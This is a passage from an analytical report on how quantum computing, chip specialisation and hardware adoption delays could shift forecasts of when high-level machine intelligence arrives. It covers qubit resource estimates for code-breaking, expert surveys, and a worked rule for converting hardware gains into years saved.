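Loading the data also takes time. An algorithm that uses the sign-flipping step Q times on N items, with a total error of ε, needs roughly N × Q² ÷ ε examples. For a million items, 10 uses and an error of 1%, that is 10^10 examples, which would take about 28 hours if each needed one 10-microsecond operation. For data too large to store easily, say 10^15 numbers (4 petabytes at 32 bits each), even one operation per number would take over 300 years. The rotations can happen in any order, so a larger machine might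 do many at once, but Zhao and colleagues leave that to future work.

The result matters most when data arrive too fast to store and keep changing, as in particle colliders or surveys of the sky. In those cases, classical machines that are short of memory also need vastly more examples. AI developers, by contrast, can store their training text and are limited by arithmetic and memory bandwidth. The theorems also cover only simple linear methods, not yet deep networks. Both Google results therefore have almost no present effect on the compute needed to reach high-level machine intelligence, although they weaken the older claim that quantum computers can't learn anything useful from classical data.

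### Extra compute or new algorithms?

Sevilla and Moreno (2019), in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, recommend treating quantum computing as a "black box accelerator". They think it could lead to a compute overhang, in which a jump in available computing power suddenly makes known but slow methods practical. They don't expect it to produce fundamental new ideas about AI, because quantum algorithms have so far sped up problems that people had already defined precisely, such as factoring, and Sevilla and Moreno know of no case in which quantum computing showed researchers how to define a problem.

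This is a good default, as long as the forecaster counts the extra compute only for paths that have a suitable quantum algorithm. On the evidence above, logical search in hybrid AI is the clearest candidate, but its speed-up is quadratic, which fails the crossover test. If quantum search became practical, it would favour AI designs that rely on raw search, a possibility Sevilla and Moreno raise among their open questions.

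Tang's work is a partial exception to their claim about ideas. Tang found a fast classical algorithm by studying a quantum one, so research on quantum computing improved ordinary software without anyone building a quantum computer. A forecaster could count such gains as algorithmic progress, though one good example doesn't justify a large estimate of them.

Sevilla and Moreno also ask whether quantum computers could improve classical ones. Materials science is among the most promising uses of quantum simulation, and a better material for chips would lower the price of compute on every path. This approach avoids the loading problem because a molecule's description is short. However, it is slow because a chipmaker would still have to turn the material into a product. It also helps only if classical simulation and laboratory work would have missed the material or found it much later.

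They were originally concerned with AI safety and found quantum computing mostly irrelevant to current research in that field. The main exception is monitoring, because nobody can copy a quantum state or read it partway through a calculation without disturbing it. An overseer could therefore see a quantum subroutine's inputs and outputs, but not what happened in between.

### Quantum computers and the limits of computation

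Some writers expect quantum computers to solve problems that no ordinary computer could solve in any amount of time. Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, trace this hope to a misunderstanding. Alan Turing proved that no single program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A quantum computer can't do it either, because a classical computer with enough time and memory can simulate everything a quantum computer does. Both can therefore solve the same problems, differing only in the number of steps they take.

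A qubit's amplitudes can take infinitely many values, but Holevo's theorem shows that we can't read an infinite amount of information from it. Researchers also don't expect quantum computers to quickly solve the hardest problems whose answers are easy to check, though nobody has proved that they can't. These problems include many planning and scheduling tasks.

Grabowska and Gunia go too far in concluding from these limits that quantum computers can't bring about superintelligence through a rapid rise in computing power. HLMI only has to do what people already do, and there is no good evidence that people solve problems beyond Turing's limit. A machine could match or exceed that level without computing anything uncomputable, so the useful question is still how many steps a quantum computer saves.

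Their case is better on speed, which they consider separately. Studies of reinforcement learning have found quadratic speed-ups in how an agent chooses its actions, but the agent still has to learn from its environment one interaction at a time. If those interactions take 80% of the running time, even instant decisions would make training only 1.25 times as fast.

Grabowska and Gunia also examine the idea that human intelligence depends on quantum effects in the brain. If it did, a faithful brain simulation might need a quantum computer, which would completely change the requirements for that path. They find insufficient evidence for this idea, so a forecaster can reasonably assume classical hardware when estimating what brain simulation would require.

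## Estimating when useful quantum computers arrive

A quantum speed-up can change a forecast only if a large enough machine exists before HLMI does. Nobody has designed a quantum program that would help train a frontier model, so forecasters cannot directly estimate when a quantum computer could run one. They use code-breaking as a stand-in because researchers have worked out in detail the computing resources it requires. The usual benchmark is breaking RSA-2048, a widely used encryption scheme, by factoring a number 2,048 bits long.

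To estimate when a quantum computer will be able to do a useful task, a forecaster counts the logical qubits and operations the task needs and converts them into physical qubits and running time. The forecaster then compares these requirements with existing machines and companies' plans.

### From logical qubits to a machine

Gidney (2025), a researcher at Google, works through this whole conversion in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*. Gidney's program needs about 1,400 logical qubits for its data and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, spread over about nine runs of 12 hours each.

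The length of a run determines how reliable each logical qubit has to be. Error correction checks every logical qubit a million times a second. With 1,600 of them, a figure Gidney rounds up to be safe, a run contains

1,600 × 43,200 seconds × 10^6 ≈ 7 × 10^13

chances for an uncorrected error. If the risk each time is 10^-15, about 93% of runs finish without one.

Gidney assumes that one physical operation in 1,000 fails. At that rate, the surface code reaches an error rate of 10^-15 with a grid 25 qubits wide, which takes 1,352 physical qubits per logical qubit, including the space between grids. Idle logical qubits can share an extra layer of checks, which reduces this to 430 physical qubits each.

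| Part of the machine | Logical qubits | Physical qubits for each | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle storage | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Active storage | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Space for carrying out gates | 126 | 1,352 | 170,352 |
| Total | 1,537 | | 897,864 |

Allowing for failed runs, the job takes about five days. A forecaster can make a rough estimate of the number of qubits needed with far less work. *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) multiplies 4,096 logical qubits by 729 physical qubits each to get about 3 million physical qubits, roughly three times Gidney's total. This shortcut ignores running time, though, so it could count a machine as useful even if the job would take a century.

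### How fast the requirements have fallen

Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that the task would require 20 million physical qubits. Gidney's later estimate is twenty times lower but makes the same assumptions about hardware, so the reduction came entirely from better algorithms and error correction. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) reports that the estimated requirement fell from about a billion qubits in 2010 to a million in 2025. For code-breaking, that was equivalent to a 58% annual increase in the number of available qubits.

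The number of qubits required can't keep falling forever. Gidney saw no way to cut it by another factor of ten on the same kind of hardware, but within a year other researchers had done so by assuming different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) uses codes that store many logical qubits in one block, which requires links between distant qubits. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) uses superconducting "cat" qubits, which strongly suppress one of the two main kinds of error, and assumes that this kind never occurs.

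Google's team kept to a flat grid but chose an easier target, the 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption that protects Bitcoin and much of the web. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it would take to break this encryption.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
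| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, links between neighbours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | 0.9 million | 5 days | The same |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Long-range links |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 23,000 | 3 days | Cat qubits with no bit-flips |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | About 20 minutes | Flat grid, links between neighbours |

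The design with the smallest number in the table isn't necessarily the one engineers could build first. Babbush and colleagues object that Webster's design needs ten links per qubit, that nobody has simulated its codes extensively, and that it lacks an efficient decoder (a program that works out which errors occurred). They think half a million simple qubits would probably be easier to make. Google builds simple grids of qubits, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but nobody has yet demonstrated a superconducting chip with the links Webster's design requires.

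Estimates also depend on how fast the hardware runs. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) presents a design with very few qubits, and experimenters have trapped more than 6,000 atoms in one array. But they have so far computed with only hundreds of atoms, and atoms work 100 to 1,000 times more slowly than superconducting circuits. Webster and colleagues estimate that breaking RSA-2048 within a month takes under 100,000 qubits if each round of error correction lasts a microsecond, but 9.5 million if each round lasts a millisecond.

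Published estimates may also start to lag behind the best private ones. Google's elliptic-curve program needs either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. The company withheld the circuits for security reasons but published a cryptographic proof that it has them. A few months later, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cited an estimate of 40 million gates for the same 1,450 logical qubits.

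### Machines and roadmaps

Current hardware is much smaller than a useful quantum computer would need to be. Google's Willow chip has 105 qubits. In late 2024 Google used it to store one logical qubit on grids 3, 5 and 7 qubits wide, and each increase in width cut the error rate by a factor of about 2.1. The widest grid stored information more than twice as long as the chip's best physical qubit. Earlier chips had mostly been too noisy for extra qubits to help, so this result removed a serious doubt about whether error correction would work in practice.

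Willow is still far from what Gidney assumes. Its logical qubit had an error rate of about 0.14% per round. If each two-qubit increase in the grid's width continued to reduce that rate by a factor of only 2.1, reaching 10^-15 would take a grid about 81 qubits wide, or some 13,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, ten times Gidney's figure. Willow's physical error rate is about 0.3%, and lowering it to the 0.1% Gidney assumes would reduce the number of physical qubits needed about tenfold.

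Quantinuum uses trapped ions, which are slower but more accurate. Its Helios machine, launched in November 2025, has 98 qubits with an error rate below 0.1%, and the company reported turning them into 48 logical qubits. Two physical qubits per logical qubit provide far too little protection for a five-day calculation. Quantinuum aims to have a fully fault-tolerant machine, Apollo, in 2029.

IBM made a chip with 1,121 qubits in 2023 and has since concentrated on smaller, more accurate ones. Its roadmap includes Kookaburra in 2026, which combines error-corrected memory with processing. Starling, planned for 2029, would have 200 logical qubits and run 100 million operations, and Blue Jay, planned for 2033, would have 2,000 and run a billion. Google's smaller elliptic-curve program needs six times as many logical qubits as Starling would have, but Blue Jay would have enough qubits and probably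 enough operations to run it. IBM delivered the qubit counts it had promised for 2022 and 2023, but error-corrected machines are a harder target, so 2033 is better treated as an early estimate than a central one.

### IBM's 2029 machine beside a training run

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations, which is about 5 × 10^18 times Starling's limit of 10^8 quantum operations.

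This comparison is rough. It understates the gap in raw work, because a quantum operation acts on one or a few qubits, while a 16-bit multiplication takes hundreds of single-bit steps. But 10^8 operations is the limit for one unbroken calculation, and Starling could do many in a row. If each took 20 minutes, an illustrative figure, it could do about 6,500 in three months, which would add less than four of the missing 19 orders of magnitude.

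More importantly, the number of classical steps that each quantum operation replaces depends on the problem. In a simulation of electrons, 10^8 quantum operations might do what no classical computer could. With a quadratic speed-up, the best available for general search, they replace at most 10^16 classical steps, which one H100 can do in ten seconds. At that speed-up, matching the number of steps in Grok 4's training would take about 2 × 10^13 quantum operations in one unbroken calculation, over 200,000 times Starling's limit of 10^8, and would still require a suitable algorithm.

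### Sevilla and Riedel's forecast

Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, extrapolated from past machines rather than from roadmaps, which depend on what companies choose to promise. Their main forecast uses 39 data points on superconducting computers from 2007 to 2020. They kept only the data points that set a record, fitted one exponential trend to the number of qubits and another to the error rate, and repeated this on 1,000 random resamplings of the data to get a range of estimates.

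They then combined the two trends into a measure they call generalised logical qubits, which is the number of physical qubits divided by

(1 + 4 × log(√10 × p ÷ 10^-18) ÷ log(0.01 ÷ p))²,

where p is the physical error rate and 10^-18 the logical error rate they require. With p at 0.1%, each logical qubit takes about 4,000 physical ones.

| Milestone | Logical qubits | 90% interval | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
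| Proof of concept for fault tolerance | 1 | 2026–2033 | 2030 |
| Breaking RSA-2048 | 4,100 | 2039–2058 | 2050 |

Sevilla and Riedel gave each milestone less than a 5% chance of coming before its interval. They called the model optimistic because it assumes that exponential progress continues and leaves out a possible trade-off between the number of qubits and their quality. They also said that the percentages did not quite match their own beliefs.

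The first forecast is hard to grade because the ordinary meaning of its milestone and the formula used to measure it give different answers. In ordinary language, Willow was a proof of concept for error correction, and it came more than a year before the forecast interval opened. But under the formula, a chip with Willow's error rate needs about 15,000 physical qubits to count as one logical qubit, so Willow scores 0.007. Willow also only stored information, whereas the forecast was about computation. The forecast is still open on its own terms, but someone who had relied on it would have been surprised by Willow in 2024.

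The second forecast has held up less well. At an error rate of 0.1%, its 4,100 logical qubits would require about 16 million physical qubits, 18 times as many as Gidney's design. Sevilla and Riedel extrapolated progress in hardware but assumed that the task would always need the same number of logical qubits.

A rough correction can use the growth rate from *The Quantum Tortoise and the Classical Hare* (Choi, Moses and Thompson, 2023), which extrapolates IBM's machines to 100,000 physical qubits by 2033 and 100 million by 2049, or about 54% growth a year. At that rate, an 18-fold cut saves nearly seven years, which would move the median from 2050 to about 2043 and the start of the interval to about 2032. If Webster's design works, its further tenfold cut would save another five years. These shifts are probably a little too large, because in Sevilla and Riedel's model falling error rates make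 the number of logical qubits grow faster than the number of physical ones.

### What experts expect

For *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts how likely it is that a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 within 24 hours will be built. On average, the experts put the chance at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within 15. They chose from bands of probability, so the low end of each range averages the bottoms of those bands and the high end averages the tops. The ten-year estimate in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) was 19–34%.

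Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025: Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?*, gives several reasons for caution about the survey. The number of respondents has fallen from 37 to 26 in two years, and the middle band runs from 30% to 70%, so two or three changed answers can move the average noticeably. None of the respondents works in China, and they answered before the designs of 2026 appeared.

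The survey's 24-hour limit would exclude Gidney's machine, which takes five days, and Webster's, which takes a month. The survey may therefore understate the chance of a large but slow machine, which could still be useful for science.

The surveys and the extrapolation conflict. Sevilla and Riedel's model gives less than a 5% chance before 2039, while even the lower reading of the survey gives 28% by about 2035. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) finds that hardware models and expert surveys still differ by roughly a decade, and puts most of the probability in the 2040s. After correcting Sevilla and Riedel's model for smaller requirements, a forecaster could defend about 30% by 2036 and 55% by 2041 for a machine able to break RSA-2048. These figures are judgements that rely heavily on the survey.

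### When a quantum computer is worth paying for

Choi and colleagues define "quantum economic advantage" as the point at which a quantum computer solves a problem faster than a classical computer of similar cost. For this to happen in a given year, the problem must be small enough to fit on that year's quantum computers and large enough to be past the crossover point, the size above which the quantum computer is faster.

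For the second condition, they estimate a handicap C, the number of classical operations that take as long as one quantum operation. A fast processor core runs 2,500 times as quickly as IBM's qubits, which they round up to 10,000. Error correction adds a factor of about 100, so C is 10^6. If the classical algorithm takes f(n) steps on a problem of size n and the quantum one takes g(n), break-even comes where

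f(n) = C × g(n).

For Grover search, n is then C², or 10^12. An algorithm that reduces n² steps to n breaks even at n = 1,000,000, and one that reduces n³ steps to n breaks even at n = 1,000. *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (2025) turns the method into a tool that finds the first year a problem of a given size meets both conditions.

The method is easy to apply, but its inputs need checking. Searching 10^12 items takes 40 logical qubits, or 40,000 physical qubits at the paper's ratio of 1,000 to one. Choi and colleagues expected IBM to reach that number in 2026 or 2027, but their own growth trend doesn't reach it until about 2031.

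They also use the wrong classical computer for AI, a cloud CPU. Dividing operations by rental cost, they get 10^8 quantum operations per dollar and 10^14 classical ones. An H100 rented for $2.50 an hour, an illustrative price, gives about 10^18 at peak. That raises C, the ratio of classical to quantum operations per dollar, from 10^6 to 10^10, even without error correction, and the break-even size for Grover search from 10^12 to 10^20. On this evidence, a quantum computer that breaks codes in the 2030s would still not help with the search problems in AI.

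### An early list of indirect effects

Quantum computers could also affect AI without running any AI program. Sevilla raised several such possibilities in *Quantum Computing*, a 2019 report for philanthropists. He did about 80 hours of research and called his answers educated guesses.

Some of his points have held up well. He expected programmers to call quantum routines from ordinary software, as they would any other service. He also expected a few large companies to own the quantum computers, which would make the machines easy to track. Finally, he pointed out that the brain doesn't seem to use quantum speed-ups, which is modest evidence that general intelligence doesn't need them.

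His hopes for quadratic speed-ups have not held up. He thought they would let AI developers solve some optimisation problems significantly faster, and noted that Grover's algorithm applies to almost any search that can run in parallel. But classical clusters stay ahead on these searches because they can split the work across many machines. He quoted 30 years as a realistic wait for general applications, which now looks long for code-breaking, though perhaps not for AI.

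He was unsure whether quantum simulation would lead to better chips and suggested that someone spend ten hours on the question, which is still open.

### Simulating materials for better chips

There is good evidence that quantum computers could simulate simple models of materials fairly early. One such model, the Fermi–Hubbard model, is a simplified picture of electrons hopping between points on a grid. Webster and colleagues estimate that 58,000 physical qubits would be enough to find its lowest energy on a 16 × 16 grid, down from the best earlier estimate of 940,000. Their design needs fewer qubits for this than for code-breaking, and each run takes minutes instead of weeks.

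It is much less certain whether this would improve chips. The Fermi–Hubbard model helps physicists understand superconductors, but a chipmaker needs results for real materials with impurities and boundaries. Sevilla observed that scientists rarely need to simulate arbitrary systems, and may do better with classical approximations or laboratory experiments. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, told him that existing methods were accurate enough for designing tiny mechanical parts. Drexler limited this claim to essentially non-electronic technologies, so it doesn't rule out a gain for transistors and wiring.

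Any new chip material would take a long time to reach products. Chipmakers were studying hafnium-based insulators in the 1990s, and Intel first sold processors containing them in 2007. If a suitable quantum computer arrived in the mid-2030s and found a good material within three years, another decade of development would put the first chips in the late 2040s. A forecaster can leave this route out of forecasts that end before 2045 and give it a small probability in longer ones.

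### Simulated data for training AI

A faster route would be to train a classical neural network on a limited number of very accurate quantum simulations of molecules. The network could then predict the properties of similar molecules with little computation.

The machine in Webster's design would produce little data. At one to four minutes per run, it could do between 130,000 and 530,000 runs a year, and one reliable answer may take several runs. Meta's *Open Molecules 2025* already contains over 100 million calculations from a classical approximation that takes less computation. Quantum results would therefore be most useful for correcting a model where that approximation fails, such as for molecules whose electrons interact strongly.

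Researchers could have such data within a year or two of getting the machine, perhaps in the late 2030s. There is little evidence yet about the benefit, since Google's learning experiment used artificial data. A better chemistry model would still be a narrow tool. It could speed up the search for chip materials, though the wait for factories would be the same, but a general system wouldn't learn much from it about most kinds of work.

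### AI that helps build quantum computers

AI is already helping researchers develop quantum computers. Babbush and colleagues report that researchers have used AI to speed up the search for better error-correcting codes. In 2024, Google DeepMind trained a neural network, AlphaQubit, to identify errors on Google's quantum chips. It made about 6% fewer mistakes than the most accurate existing method, but was too slow to keep up with a running superconducting quantum computer.

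Better error-correcting codes can save a lot of time. If engineers can build Webster's design, its tenfold cut in the number of qubits needed is equivalent to about five years of growth in qubits at 54% a year. An AI system that found another tenfold cut would bring the date forward by about another five years, but it couldn't speed up making, wiring and cooling the chips nearly as easily. A new chip takes months to make and test, so the full benefit of a better design might take two or three years to appear.

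AI will probably help more with quantum engineering as it improves, which limits how much quantum computers can speed up AI in return. An AI system good enough to take over most quantum engineering would already be close to HLMI, so the machines it designed would arrive too late to move the HLMI date much. AI's help also makes the arrival dates of HLMI and useful quantum computers correlated. In a simulated future where AI advances quickly, useful quantum computers should come earlier too, so a forecaster who draws the two dates independently will overstate how often one arrives decades before the other.

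## Working out how far the omissions shift a forecast

A forecaster who has estimated a hardware gain still has to convert it into a shift in years. That shift depends as much on how fast compute and algorithms are already improving as on the size of the gain, because fast growth would soon produce the same improvement even without the new hardware.

### The date-shift rule

Suppose effective compute starts at E₀ and grows by g orders of magnitude a year. It reaches the requirement R after t years, where

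log₁₀(E₀) + g × t = log₁₀(R).

A gain of factor m that the forecaster left out adds log₁₀(m) to the left-hand side, so t falls by

years saved = log₁₀(m) ÷ g.

R doesn't appear in the result, so someone with little idea how much compute HLMI requires can still estimate the shift. The shift grows with the logarithm of the gain, so a hundredfold gain saves only twice as many years as a tenfold one.

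If training compute grows 5 times a year and algorithms improve 3 times a year, g is 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18, and a tenfold gain saves 0.85 years, or about ten months. Cotra's long-run rates are much slower, with price-performance doubling every 2.5 years, algorithms improving at about the same rate, and spending eventually growing by only 3% a year. That makes g about 0.25, so a tenfold gain saves almost four years.

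Current data support the faster growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models grows by a factor of 5 a year. It also reports annual growth factors of 3.5 for training costs and 1.49 for chip performance per dollar, which multiply to about 5.2. The factor of 3 for algorithms is less well supported. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, cites an estimate for image recognition of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (a factor of 2.5), with an 80% interval from 0.35 to 0.75. The lowest estimate for language models is about 30% a year, or 0.11 orders of magnitude.

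| Assumed growth | Compute (orders of magnitude a year) | Algorithms | Years saved by a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 5 times, algorithms 3 times | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Compute 5 times, algorithms 30% | 0.70 | 0.11 | 1.2 |
| Compute 2.5 times, algorithms 3 times | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1.1 |
| Flat spending, chips 49%, algorithms 3 times | 0.17 | 0.48 | 1.5 |
| Cotra's long-run rates | 0.13 | 0.12 | 3.9 |

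The third row matters because the fastest growth can't last. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of only 2.5 a year. If the largest training runs keep growing by a factor of 5 a year, they will need an ever larger share of the world's chips, or ever more time on them, so their growth must eventually slow to that of the chip supply.

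The rule uses the growth rate around the forecast date, which may be very different from today's. Suppose g is 1.18 orders of magnitude a year for four years and 0.25 after that. Effective compute rises by 4.7 orders of magnitude in the first four years. If HLMI needs 5.7 orders of magnitude more than today, the project reaches it after about eight years, and a tenfold gain from new hardware cuts that to four. If HLMI needs only 4.7 orders of magnitude more, the same gain saves just ten months. New hardware saves the most time when a project would otherwise fall just short of HLMI as growth slows.

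### One-off gains and faster growth

A chip that is better by a fixed factor raises the level of compute once, whereas a technology that keeps improving faster than its rivals raises g, so its benefit accumulates. If three orders of magnitude are still missing and g is 0.25, the wait is about 12 years. An optical technology that increased compute by a further 12% a year would cut the wait to about ten years, and the reduction would be larger if more were missing. MTAIR's use of a single growth rate for all successors to silicon can therefore matter in a long forecast.

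In Hadshar's comparisons, growth rates matter much more than starting levels. Epoch AI's direct approach model started from a largest training run costing $60 million, while the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected $35 million. By the date-shift rule, with g at 1.18, that difference shifts the forecast by about two months. But the superforecasters also expected much slower spending growth and algorithmic progress. Hadshar reports that using all their inputs moved the model's median date for transformative AI from 2036 to 2065. In Cotra's model, the superforecasters' inputs moved the median from 2050 to about 2090. Hadshar attributes most of that change to growth in spending and the rate at which compute gets cheaper.

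Some forecasts give a probability for each year instead of a single date. With Cotra's own inputs, the chance that the necessary compute is affordable rises from about 8% by 2030 to 46% by 2050, an average of 1.9 percentage points a year. Spending also doubles every 2.5 years for much of that period, so g is about 0.36 and a tenfold gain saves 2.8 years. That adds only about five percentage points to the probability for a given year, because Cotra's estimate of the compute required is so uncertain. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that her distribution gives meaningful probability to everything from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP.

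### Counting only the departure from the trend

Chips have been getting more specialised for years, so a price trend fitted to AI chips already assumes some further specialisation. The gain to put into the rule is therefore

m = gain expected from specialisation ÷ gain the trend already assumes.

Suppose specialisation contributed 15% a year to a past trend. Extrapolating the trend for five years already includes another twofold gain from specialisation. If the forecaster expects a threefold gain in that time, m is only 3/2, or 1.5. With g at 1.18, that brings the forecast forward by about two months, whereas using the full factor of 3 would bring it forward by five.

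The 2023 version of Epoch AI's direct approach model has a setting, quoted by Hadshar, for yearly growth from specialisation "over and above the default projections". The setting makes sense if the default projections leave specialisation out. But a user could easily count the same progress twice by replacing those projections with the 49% yearly growth of recent AI chips and then filling in the extra setting. The same mistake is possible with Cotra's price forecast, which already allows for a sixfold gain from chips designed for deep learning. Adding another factor of 6 would move a long-run forecast about three years too early.

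### When an omission makes the forecast too early

Adding an omitted hardware effect to a forecast can move the date later as well as earlier. The date moves later if past growth came from steps that designers can't repeat, because m is then less than 1 and its logarithm is negative.

Nvidia's thousandfold gain in ten years is an extreme example. By Dally's accounting, better design contributed a factor of 400, but design can perhaps improve training only another 4 to 9 times. Someone who extrapolates the whole trend for another ten years assumes another factor of 400 from design. If the true figure is 6, m is 6 ÷ 400 = 0.015, and the forecast date should be about a year and a half later when g is 1.18, or seven years later when g is 0.25. Few forecasters extrapolate that trend in full, so the usual error is smaller.

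The size of the correction can depend on the unit used to measure performance. The 49% growth in performance per dollar is adjusted for the number of bits, so extrapolating it doesn't assume that numbers will be represented with ever fewer bits, whereas extrapolating a trend in operations of any precision would.

The discussion of Cotra's draft shows that an omission can shift near and distant dates in opposite directions. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that the report was too optimistic in assuming that compute prices would halve every 2.5 years, since they had recently taken about 3.5 years to halve. It gives an 80% chance that the report's hardware milestones would come later than predicted. Someone replied that AI chips, better networking and lower precision should make the price of AI compute fall faster than that, though perhaps only for ten years.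 Performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, which supports the reply so far. But if those gains run out, a forecaster who extrapolates them to 2050 will predict dates that are too early.

Another reply pointed out that rising investment in chip factories may also have contributed to the trend. The cost of a leading factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25. At those rates, a single factory would cost as much as the world's yearly output by around 2080. A defender of the trend answered that each factory also produces more, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. That weakens the objection for the next decade or so, but at some point nobody could pay for the next factory.

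### Which path comes first

A gain that helps only one path can change the order in which the paths succeed. In an illustrative case, two paths have the same growth in effective compute. The base-10 logarithm of the compute required has a mean of 30 for the first path and 33 for the second, with a standard deviation of 2 for each.

If the two errors are independent, the gap between the requirements has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83. The second path comes first when the gap is below zero. Zero is 1.06 standard deviations below the mean, so the probability of this is about 14%. A tenfold gain lowers a path's requirement by one order of magnitude, which narrows or widens the mean gap by 1, depending on which path gains.

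| Path with a tenfold gain | Chance that the second path comes first | Average years saved, g = 1.18 | Average years saved, g = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 14% | 0.85 | 3.9 |
| Second only | 24% | 0.16 | 0.7 |
| First only | 8% | 0.76 | 3.5 |

The last two columns give the average change in the date of whichever path succeeds first. Helping the second path saves much less time because the first path usually wins anyway. There is a useful shortcut for this:

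average years saved ≈ log₁₀(m) ÷ g × chance that the path comes first.

The chance should be the average of its values before and after the gain. For the second path, the average of 14% and 24% is 19%, and 19% of 0.85 years is 0.16 years.

The shortcut shows why a large gain for an unlikely path, such as brain simulation, may hardly affect a forecast of the date, though the gain can still matter a great deal to someone who wants to know what kind of HLMI to prepare for. In the example, a hundredfold gain for the second path raises its chance of coming first to 36%, and a thousandfold gain makes the two paths equally likely to come first.

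The result also depends on assuming that the two paths are independent. If HLMI needs more compute than expected on one path, it may well need more on the other. With a correlation of 0.5, the second path has only a 7% chance of coming first, or 16% if it gets its own tenfold gain. A forecaster with seven paths would do better to simulate them all, including any effect of early success on later funding.

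### From chip design to deployment

The rule assumes the new hardware is ready when the project needs it. A chip takes roughly 18 months to three years to go from the start of design to production, and then buyers have to adopt it.

Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates show how much adoption can vary. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rose from 20% of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later. That is close to a best case, because Nvidia already led the market and its customers' software already ran on its chips. Amazon's Trainium2 first appears in the data for early 2024. Priced at what Amazon pays its suppliers, it had about four times the performance per dollar of an H100. Almost two years later, it accounted for only about 2% of spending and 4% of the computing power sold. The small share is partly because Amazon builds the chip mainly for its own data centres, but high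 performance per dollar doesn't guarantee rapid adoption.

Large clusters also need buildings and electricity. According to Epoch AI, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, though work can start before the chips are ready. A chip design begun in late 2026 would produce chips between mid-2028 and late 2029, and those chips might fill large clusters about a year later.

Let T be the date when the clusters are ready. The gain can't move HLMI to a date before T, and it doesn't affect forecasts that already fall before T. Suppose T is the start of 2030 and growth is so slow that the rule gives a shift of four years. A forecast of 2029 doesn't change, a forecast of 2031 can move by at most one year, and a forecast of 2050 can move by the full four.

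New chips also have to work alongside old ones. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and would normally buy another 150 in the coming year. If it spends a third of its budget for new compute on chips that provide ten times as much compute per dollar, it ends the year with 100 + 100 + 500 = 700 units instead of 250. With g at 1.18, this 2.8-fold increase brings the forecast forward by less than five months, compared with ten months for a full tenfold gain.

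### Quantum computing as two probabilities

With quantum computing, the most likely gain for AI is none at all. A forecaster can start from

chance of an effect = chance of a useful speed-up × chance that the machine arrives in time.

A speed-up is useful if it passes the crossover test on work that limits progress towards HLMI. Nobody has found an algorithm that does this, so the first probability should be small. The example below uses 3%, which is a judgement. For the second probability, the estimates for a code-breaking machine are 30% by 2036 and 55% by 2041, which might extend to 10% by 2032 and 80% by 2050.

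Suppose that in 2026 one person expects HLMI in 2032 and another expects it in 2050. The first assumes that today's fast growth continues, and the second assumes that growth has slowed to Cotra's long-run rates.

| | HLMI in 2032 | HLMI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the machine arrives in time | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of a useful speed-up | 3% | 3% |
| Chance of an effect | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| Years saved by a tenfold gain | 0.85 | 3.9 |
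| Average shift | 1 day | 5 weeks |

The person with the short forecast can ignore quantum computing. For the long forecast, a 2.4% chance of a shift of up to four years is more informative than an average shift of five weeks, because the date doesn't move in the other 97.6% of cases. The five-week average is also probably too high, since a machine that arrived in 2048 could save at most two years. Someone who thinks 3% is far too low could use 10%, which raises the average shift to about four months.

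Most forecasters have a range of dates, and the late end matters most. Suppose someone gives HLMI an 80% chance of arriving in 2032 and a 20% chance of arriving in 2050. The chance that a large quantum computer arrives first is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 80% = 24%, more than twice the 10% for 2032 alone. Two-thirds of that 24% comes from the 2050 date. The calculation treats the arrival dates of HLMI and the quantum computer as independent.

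### A test against prices in the mid-2020s

The target dates for two sets of forecasts of the price of compute have now passed. In 2020 Cotra predicted 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar for 2025, and in 2022 she raised the figure to 3.8 × 10^18. The superforecasters' median forecast, also from 2022, comes to 7 × 10^17 for the end of 2024. In 2023 Hadshar compared the superforecasters' figure with Cotra's revised one and judged that both were already wrong, and that the superforecasters had missed by more.

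The forecasts use different units, however. Cotra's figure is for achieved speed at bulk prices, while the tournament asked for the lowest retail price of a billion operations per second. A fair test therefore needs a separate conversion for each.

For Cotra, the conversion can start from actual chip sales.

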